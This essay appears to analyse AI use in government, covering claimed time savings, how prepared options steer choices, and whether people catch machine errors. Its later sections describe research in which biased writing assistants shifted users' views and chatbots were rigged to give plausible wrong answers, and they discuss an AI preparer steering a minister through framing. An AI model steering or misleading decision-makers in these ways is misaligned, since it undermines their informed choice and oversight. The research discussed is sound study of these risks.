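The Department for Transport estimates that its consultation tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and that it has saved about 15,000 hours so far. The department based the first estimate on rough survey costs and its researchers' experience, and the second on a comparison with a scenario in which people rigorously analysed every reply.

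The tool had processed 200,000 replies containing about 8 million words, an average of 40 words each. Saving 15,000 hours on them works out at four and a half minutes per reply. Careful manual coding might take that long, since researchers have to agree on themes and read some replies twice. But the evaluators mention that some government consultations analyse only a sample when there are too many replies. Compared with what officials would have done without it, the tool may have saved much less time while giving them a fuller analysis.

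In its evaluation, officials who reviewed the proposed themes reported taking an average of 160 minutes for every 100 replies they read, with a range from 45 minutes to five hours. That is little time compared with thousands of hours of coding. The department recommends that officials spend their time on this review and on drawing conclusions, and treats a formal check of the ticks as optional.

The most direct comparison comes from town planning in England, where local councils must consult on their plans for housing and land use. The councils of Greater Cambridge worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, a tool that summarises the replies. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), by MHCLG Digital, the digital team of the ministry responsible for housing and planning, reports that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes in the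 first trial. The same task took 18.5 hours by hand, so the tool was about 69 times faster.

The ministry then paid for tests in five other planning authorities. The authorities supplied figures for how long earlier consultations had taken to summarise by hand, and planning officers reviewed the new summaries. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports a time saving of around 90 per cent, which would make the work ten times faster. That figure excludes preparation, and some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details from replies, formatting data and rerunning the tool until its output was usable. Officers would have had to do part of this anyway, at least where they publish the replies. But 18.5 hours is only about two and a half working days, so for consultations as small as the three in Cambridge, two weeks of preparation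 would take longer than writing the summaries by hand.

Larger consultations leave more room to save time. The London borough of Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and three months to process them and prepare a revised plan. A planning officer there called PlanAI a powerful support tool that could not replace officers' expertise. The team found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. In Greater Cambridge, about 5 per cent of respondents to the latest plan chose not to have AI summarise their comments, so officers analysed those by hand. Timing only the software leaves out the time spent on these errors and opt-outs.

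### Amendments and explanatory notes

Members of parliament can submit thousands of amendments to a bill, and officials have to deal with all of them before the debate. In France, officials collect the amendments after the deadline, look for similar earlier ones, send each to the right ministry and write briefing notes for the minister who will speak in parliament. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that the French finance ministry adapted to write neutral summaries of amendments.

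People often quote this project as having handled about 5,400 amendments to the 2024 finance bill in under ten minutes, but simpler software did that work, not the language model. A program that looks for key terms and follows rules automatically assigned 94 per cent of the amendments to a type of specialist within the tax department. Another simple method, which compares the wording of texts, found that about one sixth of the amendments had existing counterparts, so staff could reuse earlier work. Gesnouin and colleagues remark that neither task needs advanced machine learning. They don't report how long the routing takes by hand, and the share of amendments assigned correctly could be lower than 94 per cent.

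The language model summarizes amendments, which average about two pages each. French officials process tens of thousands a year, so the summaries could save a great deal of reading. These officials work to a deadline set by parliamentary rules. The time saved may let them prepare a better answer for the minister, but it would not bring forward the debate, which parliament schedules. Faster summaries might even lead to more amendments, since some members already submit them in bulk to slow bills down.

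In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker surveyed similar tools elsewhere. He reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts at obstruction, so that staff can compare amendments much faster than by hand. Italy's lower house backs a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a programme called Ulysses to classify legislative material, and has added a chat tool for staff. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill.

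None of these includes a time in hours or days. The Italian claim is plausible, since computers are good at grouping near-identical texts, but it has no number to put into the formula. New Zealand's test covered the notes that accompany a bill, and writing a note faster speeds up a law only if the bill was waiting for the note.

Stokel-Walker also mentions an AI tool that a member of the public in Estonia built to look for mistakes in bills. It flagged a problem that let online casinos avoid tax, at a cost of about €2 million a month. A ministry that catches such a mistake before a law passes doesn't have to go back to parliament to correct it. This could save more time than fast drafting, but a trial that times only the first draft would not measure that saving.

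### Up to 70 per cent

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write and revise laws. The government said the system could speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. This is the only prominent figure for a whole lawmaking process, and it was a projection made just after the office was approved.

The claim could mean two things. If the process takes 70 per cent less time, a law that took ten months would take three. If the process runs at 1.7 times its old speed, the same law would take a little under six months, which is a cut of about 41 per cent. The speed-up formula gives the share of the cycle that preparation would have to occupy for each version to be true, provided that the other stages take as long as before:

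| Preparation becomes | Share needed for 70 per cent less time | Share needed for 1.7 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | Impossible | 82 per cent |
| 5 times faster | 88 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 10 times faster | 78 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Instant | 70 per cent | 41 per cent |

If preparation took a third of the cycle, as in the imaginary plug standard, neither version would be possible. But the Emirates may be a better place to try than most. The cabinet drafts federal laws, and the Federal National Council, the closest thing to a parliament, has an advisory role. With less bargaining to wait for, preparation probably takes a larger share of the time than in a country where an elected chamber can reject a bill. A figure that is believable in Abu Dhabi could therefore be far out of reach elsewhere, more because of the political system than the software.

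The office also planned to link laws to court rulings and public services so that AI could suggest changes as problems appear. This could shorten the time before preparation starts. If officials would otherwise take two years to notice that a rule about heaters causes trouble, noticing in two months would save more time than instant drafting could. The saving would be hard to measure because somebody would have to establish when the trouble began.

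"Up to" means that this figure is also a ceiling. To test it, the government would need to compare how long similar laws took to go from proposal to law before and after the office started work. Like the American Transportation Department's 30-day target, the figure is an official's hope rather than a measured result.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

The clearest comparison between people and software comes from the military. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while an AI tool produced ten in about eight seconds.

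The software was 120 times faster for the whole batch and 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans were unworkable in ways that were easy to miss. Air Force officers reportedly gave the example of a plan that relied on a sensor unsuited to the weather. Someone who knows the sensors has to check for such mistakes, and the software's eight-second time doesn't include that check.

Suppose, for illustration, that checking one plan takes two minutes. Making and checking three human plans would then take 22 minutes, and ten AI plans would take just over 20. Most of the time saving disappears, though the commander has ten options instead of three. If the software offered only three plans, making and checking them would take about six minutes, saving 16. The number of plans the software offers therefore affects the total time far more than whether it takes eight seconds or eighty to produce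 them. This calculation also assumes that checkers find the faults.

The third experiment produced better news about quality. The Air Force rated 97 per cent of the best tool's plans as viable and only 48 per cent of the human ones. If these ratings held up in practice, checking would become much less of a burden and the human plans would be the ones to worry about. There are good reasons to be careful with them:

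- The scenarios were unfamiliar to the staff, who might do much better on the kind of problem they train for. On the other hand, war often presents unfamiliar problems, so the test isn't an unreasonable one.
- The winning tool worked with data that people had tidied in advance. In a real operation someone would have to do this while the clock ran, and the planners in the English councils needed up to three weeks for the equivalent job.
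- The comparison set the best of the tools against human plans in general. Choosing the best performer after the results are in makes the software look better than a typical tool would.

The Air Force also counts 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out, and generating courses of action is one of them. If all 13 took the same time, making that one instant would shorten the process by about 8 per cent. The steps surely differ in length, so the true figure might be much higher or lower, and the DASH results don't show what it is. The Air Force designed, ran and reported these experiments itself, using software from companies that hope to sell it, so an independent evaluation would be very useful. Ideally it would time crews from the first report of a threat to an executable order, with and without the tools, and count the faulty plans that went undetected.

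### Tasks and whole decisions

No one timed a whole decision in any of the measured cases. The public calendars of the Scottish consultation and the water review come closest, but they give only the real elapsed time, with nothing to compare it to. The British and French figures and the DASH times cover tasks within preparation. Only the Emirati figure concerns the whole process of making a law.

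| Case | What the figure covers | Result | Compared with | Who checked the output | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, water review | Sorting over 50,000 replies, then checks | 2 hours plus 22 hours | No manual time | Groups of experts, on a sample | Measurement |
| Consult, Scotland | Checking one answer | Median 23 seconds | No manual time | Six officials | Measurement |
| Consult, benefits | Checking one answer | Median 19 seconds | No manual time | 125 reviewers | Measurement |
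| Consult, all government | Analysing consultations for a year | 75,000 days saved | Present manual work | Nobody yet | Forecast |
| UK Department for Transport tool | Responding to a medium-sized consultation | 50 to 70 per cent saved | Full manual analysis | Officials reviewed themes | Estimate |
| PlanAI, Cambridge | Summarising three consultations | 16 minutes | 18.5 hours by hand | Project team compared quality | Measurement |
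| PlanAI, five authorities | Summarising replies, without data preparation | About 90 per cent saved | Earlier manual summaries | Planning officers | Measurement |
| France, finance bill | Routing about 5,400 amendments | Under 10 minutes | No manual time | None given | Measurement |
| Italy, Brazil, New Zealand | Sorting, research and explanatory notes | No time given | None | None given | Description |
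| United Arab Emirates | Making a law | Up to 70 per cent faster | No baseline given | Nobody yet | Forecast |
| DASH-2 | Generating courses of action | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Staff made 3 in about 16 minutes | US Air Force | Measurement |
| DASH-3 | Share of plans rated viable | 97 per cent for the best tool | 48 per cent for human plans | US Air Force | Measurement of quality |

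## How does the way options are prepared shape what gets chosen?

The software that produced ten courses of action in eight seconds for the US Air Force also determined which ten plans people saw. Whoever prepares a decision has to describe the options, choose what to compare them with, put them in some order and leave most possibilities out. Often they also mark one option as the recommendation, or arrange for it to happen if nobody objects. All of this can change what people choose, even when every statement in a minister's briefing papers is true.

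### Wording and comparisons

The best-known demonstration that wording affects choice is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of them. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other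 description.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so the certain 200 looks better than the gamble. Losing 600 doesn't feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so the gamble looks better when the description counts deaths.

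One objection is that the descriptions aren't quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a sensible reader might take it to mean at least 200. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that people are irrational, but it doesn't help a minister much, because official papers often leave things out too. Expertise may not help much either, since Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

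They also describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the risk of an illness from 20 per cent to 10. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. A ministry could likewise say that a recall "halves the risk from faulty heaters" or that it "ends the risk from last year's model". Both descriptions might be true, and somebody has to choose which one to use.

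What the papers put side by side matters as well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions on the same questionnaire:

| Decision | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain $240 for certain | 25 per cent chance to gain $1,000 |
| Second | Lose $750 for certain | 75 per cent chance to lose $1,000 |

Seventy-three per cent of the students chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 students saw the totals, all of them chose the better pair.

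Ministries often separate decisions like this. The recall reaches the minister on Monday and the inspection budget in March, and each looks reasonable on its own. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would need computers to combine real decisions of any complexity, which is a good argument for using AI to prepare options. But the software will combine the recall and the budget only if somebody thinks to give it both.

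### The option already selected

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays selected, if the person choosing does nothing. A drafted recall order works almost like a default if the minister can sign it in a minute but would have to wait a month for any other option.

For a long time, defaults seemed to have a very strong effect on choices. Columbia Business School summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, which covered 58 experiments with 73,675 participants in total. On average, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. According to the summary, this means that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27 per cent more. That seems to mean percentage points, because a shift of 0.68 standard deviations would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 per cent to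 about 77 per cent.

Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average in a meta-analysis. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. After they corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the average fell to 0.04.

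The data set classes defaults as "structure" nudges, according to a copy on the software site R-universe. For this category, the correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted "no effect" about as well as "some effect". When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by three to one. They didn't estimate defaults separately. The data set also applies the label "default" loosely. One experiment it counts as a default tested whether people pour more into elongated glasses, which has little to do with signing a recall order.

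*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, reopened the argument. It points out that 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, and that the corrections reach an average near zero by assuming that true effects form a symmetric bell curve. A large part of a curve centred near zero is negative, so the methods imply that researchers found those negative effects and never published them. That may be true, but the same data would appear if most nudges did little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The post's average for only the positive part of the curve is 0.26 with Maier and colleagues' method and 0.44 with a similar one.

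Those two figures are less impressive than they seem. The post puts the spread of true effects under Maier and colleagues' method at 0.3, and the positive half of a bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, averages 0.24. So the positive effects would average about this much even if nudges were as likely to backfire as to work.

For someone preparing options, though, the spread of effects may matter more than the average. The dispute is about whether nudges move people in the direction the designer intended, but both sides agree that effects vary a great deal. A ministry worried about accidental steering should also count the effects that go the wrong way, because an average near zero is compatible with presentation changing many decisions unpredictably. The effects of defaults also vary widely. White and colleagues (2021) note in *The Limits of Defaults* that chance accounts for only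 about 2 per cent of the variation between studies, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one.

White and colleagues suspected that some of this variation came from how long people had to decide. They ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and pooled them with four pilots. They reported that defaults had a bigger advantage when people decided quickly, and that the advantage was trivial or absent when people had longer.

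If AI cuts the preparation of a plug standard from twelve months to one and the minister still takes her usual fortnight to decide, the draft has no more influence than before. If the ministry also cuts her fortnight to an afternoon, the draft probably gains influence just as she loses the time to question it. Laboratory decisions are much quicker than ministerial ones, so the experiments can't show how much time she would need for the draft's advantage to disappear.

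### Order and early suggestions

When a group votes on options two at a time, the order can decide the result. Suppose three officials disagree about the heater:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Recall | Warning | New standard |
| Trade | Warning | New standard | Recall |
| Safety | New standard | Recall | Warning |

If they first vote between the recall and the new standard, the standard wins by two to one, then loses to the warning by two to one. If they start with the warning and the standard, the warning wins, then loses to the recall. Whichever option enters last wins, so the official who writes the agenda can choose the result, as long as her colleagues vote for what they prefer at each step and don't see what she is doing.

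*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) tested this kind of control in practice. According to its abstract, the agenda alone seems able to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but the limits of that range were not yet known. If the three officials had all preferred the recall, changing the order would not have led them to choose the warning.

When a minister reads options alone, one that arrives early can affect which others she goes on to examine. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with three groups of ten airline pilots who had to change a flight's route in mid-air. The first group had to sketch its own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. The second could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits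 on turbulence and rain. For the third, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, but these pilots could still request other routes or sketch their own.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north around it. The computer's route passed close to the storm. In each of the two groups that could get suggestions, nine of the ten pilots chose that route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch routes. Four of the sketch-only pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 did.

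Layton and colleagues explained the result by how the pilots examined the routes, not by too much trust in the computer. Pilots who sketched a route chose it one leg at a time, so they had to zoom in on the point where the shorter path turned towards the storm. There they started to wonder whether the forecast was right, and most chose a path that stayed farther from the storm. Pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake, but the finished option had removed the step at which pilots would have thought about the uncertainty. The designers had predicted such an effect in general but didn't see that this storm would produce it until the results came in.

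In the second case, suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes flew south into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route. Having people always work out their own options would mean accepting results like this one.

Layton and colleagues chose the weather in the third case to make the computer suggest a poor route. The computer treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who could only sketch routes. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

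Nine of the ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them then rejected the western route because it had some turbulence near the end, and accepted the computer's eastern route because it was the only one left, without checking it as strictly. One of them told the experimenters afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A minister who looks at several options can likewise judge the first one less strictly than the others.

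### What is left off the list

The most complete form of control is to offer one option and let people take it or leave it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives the proposer. Their example is a school superintendent who asks local voters to approve a budget and may sincerely believe that the community needs better schools.

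Suppose the budget stays at $40 million if the vote fails, and the voter whose vote decides the result would ideally like $100 million. She dislikes a budget in proportion to its distance from 100. The fallback is 60 away, so she will accept anything that is no more than 60 away on the other side:

x − 100 ≤ 100 − 40, so x ≤ 160

The superintendent proposes 160 and wins, if a voter who is exactly indifferent votes yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume. She has approved $60 million more than she wanted and is no better off than if the vote had failed. In general, the proposer can win anything up to twice her ideal minus the fallback:

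| Budget if the vote fails | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100, so no increase |

The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, the worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum that every one of them thinks is too high. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that making agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years could raise the spending it was meant to control, because few legislators would risk leaving an agency with no budget. The same reasoning applies to emergencies, where people most want a fast decision. While a heater is burning people every week, a minister will sign a much costlier recall than she would choose from a full list of options.

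The result assumes that the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If each extra million bothers her twice as much as each missing one, the limit drops from 160 to 130. The result also assumes that nobody else can put a rival proposal on the ballot and that she expects no better offer after a refusal. If she can say no today and see a new budget next month, the threat of staying at 40 is much weaker.

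The proposer also has to know what the decision-maker wants. Suppose the superintendent thinks her ideal budget is equally likely to be 80 or 100. A proposal of 120 passes either way. A proposal of 160 passes half the time and otherwise leaves the budget at 40, for an average of 100, so he does better by asking for 120.

A right to amend changes the result most. If the voter can alter the proposal freely, she changes any figure to 100, and the superintendent's only remaining power is to propose nothing. In practice, amending takes work. If she minds that work as much as being 15 away from her ideal, she will accept any proposal up to 115. The same formal right therefore protects her less when amending is harder. AI software that redrafts an order in an afternoon could make amending easier, but this helps only if the person deciding has the software, not just the person proposing.

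Romer and Rosenthal also saw an advantage in agenda control. When voters can choose among several options, majorities may keep replacing one choice with another, as the three heater officials could, whereas a vote on a single proposal always produces a decision. They wrote that controlled agendas seem to minimise the costs of deciding. So some of the time an institution saves by sending its leaders one finished proposal may come from a transfer of power to whoever wrote it.

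### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The experiments on language models mostly study people who write with AI, as officials do when they turn a draft into advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people online to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to share its opinion in a survey afterwards.

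The language models used then are now very outdated, but the result has held up in later work. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Both were preregistered, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Participants wrote about public questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, while an assistant offered biased completions for their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. That is an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5, a large shift for a few suggested sentences.

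Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the shift occurred across the political spectrum and was larger than when people only read prewritten arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent it. The usual explanation, that people come to believe what they have written, can't fully account for the shift, because Particle.news also reports one among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Reading a suggestion while writing a sentence may be enough to change which reasons come to mind.

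*Reactive Writers* (2026) analyses 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an AI assistant that leaned positive or critical. The positive assistant often brought up global connectivity, and the critical one addiction, bullying and loneliness. People who wrote with AI covered a narrower and systematically different set of topics from people who wrote alone. In a ministry, this would work like leaving options off a list, except that the officials would believe they had drawn up the list themselves.

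Longer drafts might also influence people more. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-by-word suggestions, cites earlier findings that paragraph-length suggestions sway opinions more than short ones. Institutional drafts are usually longer than a paragraph.

These assistants may have less influence in government. Researchers biased them deliberately, whereas a ministry would presumably try to avoid bias. The participants were mostly people online, writing about subjects they may not have thought about much, while an official who has spent ten years on plug safety has firmer opinions. A survey straight after the task also can't show whether the shift lasts. On the other hand, a ministry may use one model for thousands of documents, so a small bias could push all of them in the same direction, and nobody would notice it by comparing drafts.

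### Would an aligned preparer still steer?

In the budget vote, alignment would remove most of the damage, because an AI that tried to do what the voter wanted would propose 100, not 160. But she would also accept 120 or 150, since she prefers either to 40, so you can't tell from her approval whether the AI has misjudged what she wants. In a take-it-or-leave-it vote, she would approve any proposal within 60 of her preferred budget.

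It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that served a highway department would look for the most expensive bridge that voters will accept, and it might be better at this than the officials are. The superintendent who couldn't tell whether the voter's ideal was 80 or 100 settled for 120. With software that correctly predicted the voter's ideal, he would ask for 120 if it was 80 and 160 if it was 100, and get 140 on average.

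Even an AI that serves the person deciding and knows her well has to describe the options somehow. In the disease problem, the wording determined which programme at least half of the students preferred, assuming the groups were alike. If a minister is like those students, she has no preference independent of the wording for the AI to discover and respect. Any single description it picks will decide her choice, even if it does not intend to influence her.

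Shortlists raise a similar difficulty. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a set of options is never neutral, because categories and scores have already determined what looks realistic or responsible. In Ji's view, people can have plenty of options and still have lost sight of the ones that would have mattered to them. The argument is philosophical and mainly concerns life-changing choices. A ministry picking a plug standard has less at stake than someone picking a career, but it similarly relies on categories it didn't examine.

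An aligned AI could be open about how it prepares options. It can write in one line that 200 of the 600 people will live and 400 will die, which favours neither description. It can show related decisions as a total, and the students who saw totals all avoided the worse pair. It can also explain what it left out and why.

This reply seems right, and it takes little work for the few choices of wording that matter most, but it can't cover all of them. Five points of presentation with two versions each make 32 briefings, and no minister will read 32 briefings, so the AI has to judge which differences she needs to see. Showing both descriptions also doesn't always settle the choice. The students who saw the totals could find a better answer because one pair was worth more whatever happened. The disease problem has no such answer, so a minister who notices that her preference changes with the description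 still has to decide what she cares about, though she would at least know that she was deciding it.

The flight-planning experiment partly tests whether explaining the exclusions helps. Pilots in the automatic group knew from the computer that its route assumed no turbulence and no rain, and they could change that assumption with a few clicks. In the third case, the assumption led the computer to propose the poor eastern route. A pilot who relaxed it to light turbulence and light rain would have seen the western one, but four of the ten still took the eastern route. So disclosure probably helps some people, and it works better if someone tries changing the assumption than if everyone only reads it. Interfaces can encourage that, though this takes some time.

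An AI can also list only the options it considered. If officials had framed the heater problem as one factory's mistake, even an honest list of the options it rejected wouldn't mention a new plug standard.

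## Do people catch the errors in what a machine has prepared?

A briefing can steer a minister, and it can also be wrong. A person who relies on a machine can let a mistake through in two ways. In an error of omission, the machine fails to point something out and the person misses it too. Suppose the hospital reports include burns from a second heater, the software doesn't connect them with the plug, and nobody in the ministry does either. In an error of commission, the machine recommends something wrong and the person goes along with it, as when the minister signs an order for the wrong heater even though the annex gives the right serial number.

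Errors of commission are easier to catch than errors of omission, at least in principle, because there is something to check. The minister can compare the order with the hospital reports. But if the order leaves out a second heater, she would have to read reports that nobody has asked her to read to learn about it.

### Watching the gauges

Psychologists began to measure both kinds of error in the 1990s, when airlines were giving computers more of the flying. In the best-known experiment, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people who monitored a simulated flight on their own outperformed people who had help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

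Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response and what to do about it. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

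Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the map or gauge that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen. They knew the aid could be wrong, and on average guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

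The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and the others to 83.7. It gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, or 0.127 per event, and cost them about six on the 12 events where it was wrong, or 0.516 per event. If students went on behaving like this, the aid would break even when the share of events it got wrong, w, satisfied

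0.127 × (1 − w) = 0.516 × w, so w ≈ 0.20

So the students would be better off with the aid as long as it was wrong about fewer than one event in five. This assumes that all events matter equally, which is seldom true in government. A ministry might accept a few clumsy sentences in its routine letters, but recalling the wrong heater once could do more harm than a year of faster letters does good.

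Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. Another 144 students worked either alone or in pairs as pilot and co-pilot, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so they weren't watching the screen all the time, but the second official who signs a ministry's papers doesn't watch the work all the time either. Skitka notes that a companion study with professional pilots also found that working in pairs didn't solve the problem.

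### Against the clock

Institutions often want AI because they are in a hurry, which might also make people check its work less. Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues. Participants, most of them students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, and could do it by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plans always obeyed the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, but were usually not the best available.

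Each person did the task twice. In one round, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of calling on the computer were twice as high in this round, but people's scores and their general way of working did not change significantly. Boussemart and colleagues analysed only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on either.

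The participants' accounts explain more than the averages do. Some refused to use the computer because they knew its plans weren't optimal, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. Several realised afterwards that they should have used it in the last 90 seconds, but they had felt too much pressure to think of it. The best score in the hurried round came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

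### Surrendering to a chatbot

Unlike the aid in Skitka's simulator, chatbots can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to this, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

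In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

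A later experiment paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them at once whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people solved, including those on which they had a chatbot but didn't open it:

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
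| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the whole, as with a calculator. In their data, however, they count following any wrong answer as surrender, even if the person thought hard and made the same mistake. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give on their own. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, and a wrong chatbot raised that by about 14 percentage points. The 80 per cent figure therefore overstates how often the chatbot changed somebody's mind.

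The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved slightly more puzzles on average (about 51 per cent, against 46 per cent without it). The more worrying result for a ministry is that people with the chatbot rated their confidence higher (77 per cent against 65), and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Another paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that this effect persists when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. If an official's confidence doesn't fall when the advice is bad, her colleagues can't use it to decide which of her conclusions to check.

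The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected after consulting the chatbot, from 20 to 42 per cent. Ministers seldom get such feedback, because the faults in a plug standard may take years to appear, and by then someone else may be in office.

Shaw and Nave also ran an experiment in which some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Unlike the missile planners, these people didn't turn to the machine more often, nor did they follow its wrong answers significantly more. But they were worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. Across all the experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong 7 per cent of the time. Under time pressure, this rose to 14 per cent. Similarly, a minister with ten minutes left may notice that a recall order names the wrong heater, then replace it with another wrong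 one.

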